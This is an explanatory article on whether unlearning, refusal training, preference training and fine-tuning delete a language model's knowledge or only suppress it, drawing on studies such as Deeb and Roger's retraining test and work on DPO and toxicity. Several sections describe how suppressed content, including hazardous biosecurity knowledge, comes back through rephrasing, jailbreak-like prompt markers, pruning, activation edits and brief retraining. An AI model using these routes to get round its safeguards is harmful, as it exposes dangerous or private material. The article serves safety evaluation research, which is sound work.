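# What AI models retain after post-training corrections, and whether repeated suppression harms them

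## What is a post-training correction, and how can one tell what a model has kept?

A post-training correction is a change developers make to an AI model after it has learned something they do not want it to use or show. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, which continues the text it is given. During training, such a model learns many things nobody set out to teach it, such as social security numbers, long passages of copyrighted novels, slurs, and laboratory knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Training a new model on cleaner text after every complaint would cost far too much, so developers change the existing one. Their corrections often change the output at once. It is much harder to tell whether the model has lost the content or only stopped producing it, and the difference matters as soon as someone attacks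 the model or trains it further.

### Training, and the four kinds of correction

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that together determine how it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a piece of text. Facts are not stored in single weights, so nobody can look one up and erase it like an entry in a spreadsheet. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found no reliable tools for cleanly removing specific information.

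Pretraining gives the weights most of their content. The model predicts the next token in a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct token more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller dataset, such as sample conversations, and usually changes the weights less. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The reward is based on the answer and does not directly measure what else the weights hold. Several of the studies that Anwar and colleagues review describe fine-tuning as a thin wrapper, a small learned change around abilities that remain from pretraining.

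Refusal training is the most common correction. Developers train the model on harmful or offensive requests paired with refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the primary safeguard against malicious use, but vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

Unlearning, as most papers broadly use the word, is training meant to make a model lose specified data or knowledge without retraining it from scratch. The developer supplies a forget set, which contains the material to lose, and normally a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Many algorithms do this, some by reversing the training objective on the forget set. The demand for unlearning first came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024)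 describes a case in which one person asks for deletion and another does so 31 days later. Because each request must be met within 30 days, the developer cannot handle both requests together and must correct the same model twice. Copyright suits against OpenAI and GitHub added a commercial motive. For dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues argue that unlearning would be safer than refusal, because a jailbreak cannot extract what the model lacks. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) also lists biased reasoning and toxic responses as targets.

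Model editing changes selected weights to alter a single fact. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses the stock example of making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. A good edit also holds when the prompt is reworded ("the landmark known as the Eiffel Tower can be found in ...") and leaves unrelated facts unchanged. Editing suits a developer who wants to replace a wrong or outdated fact.

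Data filtering removes unwanted material from the next model's training text and leaves the existing model unchanged. It is a correction only in a loose sense, since the new model never learns the content. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, considered it impractical to filter a pretraining corpus and repeat pretraining because the datasets are so large. Li and colleagues object instead that users may add the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning.

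### Deleted, covered or shifted

Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge that Livia Corsetti, an invented novelist, was born in Trieste. The correction may delete the fact, suppress it, or shift the model to some other behaviour.

Deeb and Roger define deletion precisely. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if and only if the mutual information between U(θ) and Y is zero, written I(U(θ); Y) = 0. In that case, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way if Corsetti had been born in Lisbon instead, and someone with full access to them could name the city no better than someone without it. The definition works only for facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Corsetti's birthplace is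 a slightly awkward case because her name sounds Italian, so a model that has truly lost the fact might still answer "Trieste" now and then.

If the correction only hides the fact, the model replies that it has no information about Corsetti, but its weights still connect her to Trieste. The model may then name the city when someone asks in Spanish or requests a short biography.

After a shift, the model gives a different kind of fluent reply, perhaps that Corsetti comes from Lisbon. If the old association survives underneath, the shift is also a covering. From outside, a shift can look like a deletion, because a model without the relevant evidence often gives a plausible wrong answer too. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, expect this of a model that never saw the data. An evaluator can therefore hardly tell from one wrong answer about Corsetti whether the correction was a shift or a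 deletion.

### Four tests, from lenient to strict

Researchers have run all the main kinds of test on one version of Llama-2, an openly available model. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made this version in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama-2 on text in which generic words replaced the names and terms of the Harry Potter books. Lynch, Guo and colleagues then tested it in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024).

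The most lenient test is to ask the model directly. An evaluator asks where Corsetti was born, or gives the opening of a passage and measures how much of the original text the model reproduces. The Harry Potter correction did well on this kind of test. The corrected model scored 77% lower than the original Llama-2 for familiarity with the books, as rated by GPT-4 from the model's completions. Direct questions are useful for measuring how often a model reveals the content in ordinary use, but a model that declines every question about Corsetti gets a perfect score whatever its weights contain.

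A stricter evaluator asks in other ways, with paraphrases, translations, role-play, multiple-choice versions, or a few worked examples placed before the question. When Lynch and colleagues swapped story completion for short trivia questions, the corrected model did slightly better than the original. Translation into Spanish and Russian undid less of the correction, but Llama-2 was weak in those languages, so the result is hard to interpret. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two unlearning methods and found that simple rephrasing, or five examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. Nobody can try every phrasing, though, so an untested one may still recover the material after a hundred others have failed.

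Evaluators can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They train a probe, usually a linear classifier, to predict the correct answer from these numbers. For easy Harry Potter questions, Lynch and colleagues found that probes did as well on the corrected model as on the original. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) likewise reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, a linear probe could still recover the outputs expected of the pretrained model. A successful probe is good evidence of retention, but a failed one is weak evidence of removal, because the probe can miss knowledge that is not easy to read from the activations on the inputs tried. Li and colleagues cite failed probes as a sign that their unlearning method is robust, yet Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail on models treated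 with RMU, a method from the same group, while jailbreaks still bring the knowledge out. The order of strictness is therefore only rough, since a well-chosen question can reveal knowledge that a probe misses.

The strictest of the four is relearning. Evaluators train the corrected model a little further and measure how fast the content returns. Lynch and colleagues used 8,000 sentences from the Harry Potter books, about a tenth of the series, and the model's familiarity with the books rose close to the level of the original Llama-2. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovery even after training on harmless, loosely related text, and takes this as a sign of suppression. But fast recovery is hard to define, because training on 8,000 sentences from the books also teaches the model their content. Deeb and Roger object that there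 is no reliable baseline for how many training steps would distinguish a hidden fact from a deleted one. A method that only slows fine-tuning would also look like removal.

Their own design avoids much of this problem. They take a set of facts that do not imply one another, apply unlearning to all of them, and then retrain the model on some (628 facts) while holding back others (157). In the example, the model would see the birthplaces of other forgotten novelists, and the evaluator would then ask about Corsetti. Nothing in the retraining data could teach the answer, so if the model says "Trieste", and regularly recovers other held-back facts too, the information was in the weights all along. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on the held-back facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Again, a high rate supports a firmer conclusion than a low one, because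 it shows that the information was present, while a low rate shows only that this attempt did not recover it.

### The model that never saw the data

The proper comparison is with a second model that had the same training except for the forget set. This comparison shows how much a model would get right anyway, which the tests do not show. If Corsetti's birthplace also appears in an interview that stays in the training text, the retrained model will name Trieste, and a correctly treated model should too. Because training involves chance, formal definitions compare distributions of models rather than single models. In a common version, borrowed from the mathematics of privacy, the probability of any outcome under unlearning must be at most e^ε times its probability under retraining, plus a small δ, and the same bound must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped.

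The reference also shows when a correction has gone too far. Lee and colleagues check whether an outsider can tell that a text was in the training data. Models are unusually good at predicting text they have trained on, so a low error reveals that the text was in the data. An abnormally high error also reveals this, because a model that had never trained on the text would predict it moderately well.

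Such a reference almost never exists for the large models that people use. Pretraining a second time is too expensive, and developers may not have records of which documents the model learned a given thing from. Yoon and colleagues suggest stand-ins, such as a copy of the model saved before the data entered training or a smaller-scale retraining study, as long as researchers state what the stand-in does and does not approximate.

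Benchmarks handle this problem in different ways. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Because these authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, an evaluator needs little compute to produce a comparison model that was never trained on the ones to be forgotten. MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books and scores six properties, including whether the model still works after repeated deletion requests. WMDP uses several thousand four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, leaving out the most sensitive parts. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Unlearning papers use it mostly to check that a model has kept its general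 knowledge.

Blind guessing scores 25% on both WMDP and MMLU. A corrected model that answers every question and scores far below 25% must still have some information about which answers are right, since it could not otherwise avoid them so consistently. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. A low ratio shows when a model that no longer prints "Trieste" still rates it above the alternatives. However, TOFU teaches the model about invented authors through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found signs that facts learned this way are easier to unlearn robustly than facts learned in pretraining, so TOFU results may overstate how well a method would work on facts about real people.

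### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Two position papers from 2026 argue that the field uses the word "unlearning" for incompatible aims. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely defined dataset, and would judge success by how closely the result matches a model retrained without that dataset. They would name other methods after what they do: suppression of likely outputs, obfuscation of internal representations, editing, refusal, or filters placed around an unchanged model. They complain that papers promise deletion but then report only that the model stopped giving the reference answers. They imagine a developer who has trained a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission. The corrected model no longer reproduces those solutions, but it may well keep the general mathematical skill it gained from them.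 Under their definition, that skill must also be removed, unless a model retrained without the solutions would have it too.

Triantafillou and colleagues make a related distinction but apply the word "unlearning" to the other side of it. They call undoing the effect of particular examples "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set gives only a sample. The reference for unlearning is therefore a model that never saw any instance of that concept or behaviour. Honouring one person's deletion request is machine unlearning for Yoon and colleagues but untraining for Triantafillou and colleagues, while stripping a model of bioweapons knowledge is unlearning only for the latter. Triantafillou and colleagues want to end confusion about what to expect of an algorithm. If the model would have handled the given examples correctly without ever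 training on them, perfect untraining changes nothing, and a developer who hoped to remove the concept will think the method broken. Their paper cites experiments in which methods that work with a complete list of corrupted training examples fail badly when the developer has found only some of them.

Although the two groups use different terms, both define success by comparison with a model retrained without something. They disagree about what should be left out. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that each qualified use came with its own guarantee and baseline. The choice of what to leave out also determines which test is relevant. Checking whether a given document was in the training data makes sense for a privacy request. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for dangerous knowledge, because a model can lose every trace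 of the documents in the forget set and still have learned the same biology from other documents.

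## Does fine-tuning remove an ability or cover it?

Refusal training, preference training and most unlearning all work by fine-tuning a model, so whether they delete anything depends on what fine-tuning does to the abilities the model already has. The idea that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper around those abilities comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, which Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. Nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do, so Jain and colleagues studied small models whose abilities they had chosen in advance.

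### A definition that ignores the final answer

Jain and colleagues split each input into x_i, which specifies the task, and x_d, the material to perform it on. In the request "count the a's in cabba", the instruction is x_i, the string is x_d, and the correct result, f(x_d), is 2. The model has the ability if, for every input that calls for this task, a linear readout (a weighted sum of the activations) at some layer gives f(x_d). A model that works out the number of a's halfway through its layers and then prints something else still has the ability to count them.

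The definition also limits each claim about an ability to a range of inputs. An 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit into 8 bits, and a language model may recognise the mood of a text in one language but not in another. The paper acknowledges that the definition is idealised, since real models rarely get every input right. The definition is also broad, because it counts an ability as present even if no later layer uses it.

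Fine-tuning can build on an old ability, f, by adding a second function, g, called a wrapper, so that the output becomes g(f(x_d)). The old ability is strongly relevant to the new task if some g gives the right output on every input of that task. It is weakly relevant if g works on the fine-tuning examples but fails on other inputs. For example, recognising a reviewer's opinion is strongly relevant to continuing a film review in the same tone. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because it works on most bad reviews but fails when a reviewer calls a film "not bad" and then praises it.

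### Counting a's and b's

The study used two kinds of model. The researchers made the first by writing a small program and using a software library, Tracr, to translate it into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They therefore knew exactly how this model counted a's. The second was a network of about 3 million weights, which they trained on strings from an artificial grammar, a set of rules for producing sequences of letters. It learned five kinds of task, including counting a letter and finding the position of its sixth occurrence. Because this network learned its abilities from training, the researchers could vary how often each letter was the one to count. That letter was a in 99.9% of cases and b in 0.1% in one version, and a in half the cases and b in 30% in another.

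They then fine-tuned models that could count a's to count b's instead. In some runs, they used only strings in which the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount. If that amount is 2 (it was 1 in the grammar experiments), one training string might have three a's and five b's, and another might have one a and three b's. A model can get all of these right by learning to count b's, but it can also keep counting a's and add 2, which requires a much smaller change. Given a string with three a's and one b, a model that has learned to add 2 to the number of a's answers 5 instead of 1. Anyone who tested it only on strings like those in the training data would wrongly conclude that it had replaced one ability with another.

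This is close to what happened. After fine-tuning on correlated strings alone, one of the compiled models gave the right number of b's for 98.3% of test strings with the fixed difference and 0.2% of those without it. When it was instead fine-tuned at the same learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) on strings without the correlation, it reached 98.8% on ordinary strings, so it could learn the task properly.

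In the grammar models, the result depended on how common b had been in pretraining. After training at the lowest learning rate on correlated strings alone, a model pretrained on data where b was rare counted b's correctly in none of the uncorrelated test strings. A model pretrained on data where b was common got 73.9% of them right after the same training, because it already had a strongly relevant ability. It also still counted a's, the original task, with 97.6% accuracy. The first model's accuracy on that task fell from 100% to 2.3%, so judging by its answers, it had lost the ability to count a's.

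### What the researchers could bring back

Jain and colleagues looked for the lost ability by pruning, which means setting chosen neurons or weights to zero. In models fine-tuned at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and correspondingly lowered accuracy on b's. In a compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60%. This is strong evidence for a wrapper, since deleting weights can hardly teach a network to count. The researchers used the correct counts of a's to choose what to delete, but a choice of a dozen neurons contains too little information to supply a counting procedure. They also checked that the pruned model gave a range of numbers instead of repeating a common one.

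Probes found the count of a's inside most of the fine-tuned grammar models too. The main exception was a model that had only a weakly relevant ability and was trained at a higher learning rate. To imitate a jailbreak, the researchers also pretrained a model with three markers for the same counting task, two of which appeared only in requests to count a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's using the third marker. Afterward, the model failed to count a's when the request used the third marker, but it counted them perfectly with either of the other two, as long as b had been common enough in pretraining.

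The relearning test gave a more mixed result. The researchers retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's and compared them with a control model that had learned to count b's but not a's. Models with a strongly relevant ability recovered within 100 to 1,000 training steps, while the control needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Models with a weakly relevant ability needed about 3,000 steps, and their lead over the control would be hard to interpret without the pruning results. In another version, closer to a real correction, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers whenever it should count a's. The ability came back about as quickly as before.

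To test whether the pattern held for ordinary language, the researchers trained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with instructions that may ask for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. The researchers tried to remove the ability to write twists in three ways: continuing training on stories without twists, doing the same but adding the instruction "twist" to stories that had none, and replacing the instruction "foreshadowing" with "twist". They then trained each model on stories with twists and measured how often it produced one. The control model had seen no twists in pretraining. The figures below are for the higher of two learning rates.

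| Earlier training | Twists before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories left out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Left out, and "twist" added to other stories | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Left out, and "foreshadowing" relabelled "twist" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining (control) | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The figures are noisy, and the classifier that detected the twists was right only 92% of the time. Leaving out twist stories also had not suppressed the ability very well. The fairest comparison is between the second row and the control, because both started at 12%. After 30 steps, the model that had once been able to write twists was well ahead. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up by this measure, although it never predicted the text of twist stories as well as the others did. Probes gave clearer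 support, detecting twists in the activations of the corrected models nearly as well as before the correction, and better than in those of the control.

### Toxicity after preference training

The counting models learned an artificial task from artificial data. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked instead at a correction that developers actually use. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same text, one preferred and one rejected. Unlike reinforcement learning from human feedback, it needs no separate model to score the answers. For a prompt x with preferred continuation y₊ and rejected continuation y₋, the model π is trained against a frozen copy of its original self, π₀, to minimise

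−log σ( β [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] ).

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected text than it was in the original model.

The model was GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. Each layer contains a block that computes a sum of 4,096 terms, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where each v is a vector stored in the weights and each m is an activation that depends on the input. Each vector makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, looked for vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe, and found some that promoted insults and obscenities. A correction could therefore work by changing these vectors or by lowering their activations.

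DPO covered the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, while the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The toxic vectors hardly changed. Every set of weights the researchers compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. But many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to an offset that steered the signal reaching the toxic vectors away from the inputs that activate them. When the researchers intervened on just seven of these toxic components, without retraining, the score rose to 0.458, about where it had started.

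Like Jain and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found that the old ability was still there. But they did not find a wrapper in the same sense, since the change in GPT-2 was spread over many layers and removing a few neurons could not undo it. They suspect, but did not test, that DPO's pull towards the original model discourages the large local changes that ordinary fine-tuning permits.

Quieter toxic vectors explain only part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, re-examined GPT-2 medium and also tested Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity that DPO did. In Llama, the toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.488, compared with 0.241 under DPO.

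The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in these blocks. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the output away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. When Yang and colleagues copied over the activations of every neuron that had moved it away, including many that promote the opposite of toxic language, they matched or beat DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and came fairly close in the other two models. The underlying vectors again stayed almost the same, so none of this points to deletion. Because the shifts are spread across so many neurons, a developer cannot judge such a correction by inspecting a few suspicious ones.

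### Evidence from larger models

Models with 8 billion weights are still small by current standards, and toxicity is only one behaviour, but the wider literature mostly points the same way. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) reviews studies that separate an ability from the part of the network that recognises when to use it. According to these studies, fine-tuning mainly alters the recognition, and when a model gets worse at other tasks, it is often because the new training has interfered with that recognition while the abilities remain. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes related evidence that about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant, and that the training mostly changes words that carry style. This is consistent with fine-tuning adding a wrapper around existing abilities, though a small dataset does not by itself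 prove that the internal change is small.

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a model or makes existing ones easier to trigger. Developers use this training to make models better at mathematics and programming, rewarding answers that a program can check. A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning, and concluded that the base models could already produce all the reasoning paths of the trained ones. For some problems, the base model found a correct path and the trained model no longer did.

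*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but solved after reinforcement learning. When the base model sampled its answers at random instead, it was right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. Pass@k measures only whether the final answer is correct, so some correct answers may have come from faulty reasoning, but 23.5% is too high to attribute to lucky guesses.

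Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They built hybrids in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the base and trained models predict different next tokens, a vector added to the base model's activations steers it towards a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The trained model determines the type. Each model has only 5 to 15 such vectors, so they cannot contain the solutions. If the base model can already carry out the steps and only fails to use them at the right time, the hybrid should do nearly as well as the trained model.

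For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the improvement on three mathematics tests. They recovered 11% for four models trained by distillation, which means fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. Two of the pairs shared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which solved roughly 69% of a set of school mathematics problems. The hybrid reached 95.5% with guidance from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 78.4% with guidance from the distilled one, although both trained models scored above 97%. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base model.

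Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, and that distillation adds something new. The first claim is better supported, because a low recovery rate might only mean that their method failed to find the right vectors, as they acknowledge. But 76% is not the whole improvement, and on a set of harder problems, the hybrids of the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning recovered only 50% and 60%. It is unclear what makes up the rest. All the tests were in mathematics.

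### When fine-tuning adds an ability, and when it destroys one

Some experiments are difficult to explain as better use of old abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a model with 4 billion weights on a family of problems called Manufactoria-HAS. The model solved none of them completely, even with 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all 100 test problems. The original model might still have been able to solve them very rarely. If it succeeded once in every 100,000 attempts, 128 attempts at a problem would almost certainly all fail. But a success rate that low is of little practical use, and "already present" would be a very loose description of the later ability.

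Another possibility, between these positions, is that training combines old abilities into new ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to test whether models could combine a fact from their weights with one from the prompt. Models fine-tuned directly on worked examples of this task scored 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed much of this gap, but only in models that had first learned, as separate skills, to recall facts and to read them from the prompt.

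Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in a game about combining numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and new types of expression, apparently by reusing solutions to smaller parts. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems made by joining two others raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on problems made by joining three from 40.3% to 69.4%. Under Jain and colleagues' definition, a model with every component of such a task would still lack the ability if no layer contained the combined result.

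Fine-tuning can also add an ability and then cover it or lose it during the same run. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked models that match images with text. Training them only on category names raised a score for semantic ability on held-out data from about 13.9 to peaks between 15.6 and 17.7, but the gain did not last. A poor score at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the model never had the ability. In language models, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that a short run mostly improved the format of the answers, while 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, a modest gain in reasoning.

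Fine-tuning can destroy an ability if the learning rate is high enough, and for corrections this is the more important limit on the wrapper account. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their compiled counting models at the highest learning rate they tried, the internal pattern for finding a's broke down, and gentle retraining did not restore it. The grammar models recovered their ability to count a's even after fine-tuning at the highest rate used for them, although probes showed some damage. Compiled networks have unusually sparse weights and are unstable in training, which may explain part of the difference.

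The paper's claims apply only to fine-tuning at learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than those used in pretraining. Developers commonly choose rates in this range, partly because higher rates also risk damaging abilities they want to keep. A correction made at these lower rates is therefore more likely to cover an ability than to remove it.

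## When a model is trained to forget facts, are they gone?

In the fine-tuning experiments, models learned to do something new, and their old abilities mostly survived underneath. Unlearning algorithms directly train a model against the text a developer wants it to forget, but they mostly don't erase facts learned in pretraining either. The model stops giving the answers, but most of them return when researchers retrain it on other facts.

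### How the main algorithms work

Ordinary training lowers a loss, −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the text y after the prompt x. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises this loss on the forget set instead. If the forget set contains the sentence "Livia Corsetti was born in Trieste", the algorithm repeatedly moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the probability of that sentence. The loss has no upper limit, because −log π grows without bound as π approaches zero, so the algorithm keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped naming Trieste. The same weights also help the model write about other towns and novelists, so eventually it can no longer write properly about anything.

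Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

Loss = −Loss_forget + α · Loss_retain.

Each step now makes the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely. The constant α sets the weight of the retain set, and with α = 0 the method is gradient ascent again. The forget term still has no limit, so a developer has to choose α and a stopping point so that the model loses the forget set but keeps the retain set.

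Negative preference optimization, or NPO, which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits the forget term itself. It is direct preference optimization without the preferred text. The developer has examples of what the model should not write and no examples of what it should write instead, so only the rejected half of the formula remains:

Loss_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ( −β · log (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) ).

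The symbols have the same meaning as in that formula. This loss cannot fall below zero. Let r be π/π₀, the probability of the forget text now relative to its probability at the start. NPO moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the step by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With β = 0.1, the factor falls to 0.18 once a passage has become 10¹⁰ times less likely, and to 0.02 once it has become 10²⁰ times less likely. A passage of 50 tokens reaches the first of these ratios when each token becomes only about 1.6 times less likely, because the passage's probability is a product over its tokens. NPO therefore changes the weights less for passages the model has already stopped producing. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than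 gradient ascent.

NPO can still do damage. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICML 2026) applied both methods to Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, over 100 deletion requests. At one learning rate, accuracy on the retained text fell from 65.5% to 6.2% with gradient ascent and to 52.3% with NPO. NPO kept the model usable partly by forgetting less, since accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to only 51.0%, compared with 9.1% with gradient ascent.

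RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues published together with the WMDP benchmark, ignores the model's output altogether. The developer picks a layer and draws a random direction u, which then stays fixed. Write h for the trained model's activations at that layer and h₀ for those of a frozen copy. The loss is

Loss_RMU = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²,

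averaged over tokens. The first term drives the activations for forget text towards a large, meaningless value, whose size the constant c determines. The second keeps the activations for all other text where they were. Training changes the weights in only a few layers, and the layers after them receive a signal they cannot use. RMU never compares right answers with wrong ones. A network could satisfy this loss by recognising text about viruses or hacking and disturbing its own processing whenever such text appears, with every fact still in place.

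### Retraining on facts that give nothing away

Deeb and Roger set out to measure whether the facts are still in place. Their criterion for removal is zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer, which nobody can calculate directly for a large model, since it would take many models trained in worlds where the answer was different. Their retraining test is a way of estimating it. Of the facts they unlearn, they call those used for retraining T and the held-back ones V, and they write the developer's task as a contest with an attacker who has the unlearned weights and the facts in T:

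U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[ Accuracy_V( Attack_T( U_{T∪V}(θ) ) ) ].

The best unlearning method is the one that leaves the lowest accuracy on V after the strongest attack, averaged over different ways of dividing the facts. Retraining on T is the only attack studied in detail. The idea is that a model that hides facts usually hides them all in the same way, such as by answering badly whenever a question concerns a date. Retraining on T undoes this behavior, so accuracy on V recovers too.

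An ordinary relearning test with enough examples to break such a habit may also teach the model the facts being tested. The facts in T can't be used to infer those in V, so Deeb and Roger could retrain Llama 3 8B on all of T for up to six passes, at six learning rates, and keep the best result.

Three of their four datasets test facts from pretraining. Years covers the dates of twentieth-century events, such as the accession of Juan Carlos I (1975) and the release of Pac-Man (1980). The second dataset is a version of MMLU with its subjects grouped into ten categories that have little in common. Four categories serve as T, one as V and five as the retain set. WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the original 3,260 questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, because many of the originals relied on the same information and would have leaked answers from T to V. Deeb and Roger ran the unlearning on plain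 sentences and the tests on multiple-choice questions, so a method could not do well merely by impairing the model's ability to handle the question format.

They compared gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on every wrong option as if it were true. Any unlearning method can reach a low score on the facts to be forgotten by ruining the model, so their main results include only runs in which accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5% of its original value. In those runs, gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the facts to be forgotten considerably, and training on wrong options lowered it less. After retraining on T, accuracy on V rose close to its original level for every method and all three datasets. The recovery rate, which is this accuracy divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, was at least 88% in every case.

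The 88% recovery rate is not the share of facts still in the weights, because guessing alone scores about 25% and keeps the rate well above zero. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one scores 53% after retraining, the recovery rate is 88%. Measured from the level of guessing, the unlearned model has regained 28 of 35 points, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge. Sampling error of up to about 5.5 percentage points on each accuracy does not change that conclusion.

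Letting the methods do more harm than the 5% limit allowed did not reliably delete the facts. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, and retraining on T still brought most of the dates back. Even without any retain term, retraining often recovered the facts. A model can apparently become useless for everything else and still retain the facts it was trained to forget. The result also does not depend on how Deeb and Roger applied RMU, since a model that Li and colleagues had treated and published themselves regained most of its lost accuracy in the same test.

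The test could miss facts that a model hides one at a time. If the model hid each date using a different part of the network, uncovering some dates would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger built a hard case to check this. They taught a model invented people's birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze that half and applied unlearning to the second, using other invented people as the retain set so that the model had to single out particular names. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set, against 82% on the retain set. The birth years were still in the model, because unlearning had not changed the layers that held them, and retraining on T quickly raised accuracy to 83%. The test therefore worked in this case, although nobody knows whether models hide facts this way by themselves. It is also limited to separate facts, and would not suit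 an ability like programming, which can't be divided into pieces that reveal nothing about one another.

### Why invented facts look easier to remove

The fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, gives invented people random birth years. No model could have learned these in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. To check for leakage, they also retrained a model that had never been exposed to any of the names. Its accuracy on the held-back names was at most 31.2%, not far above guessing.

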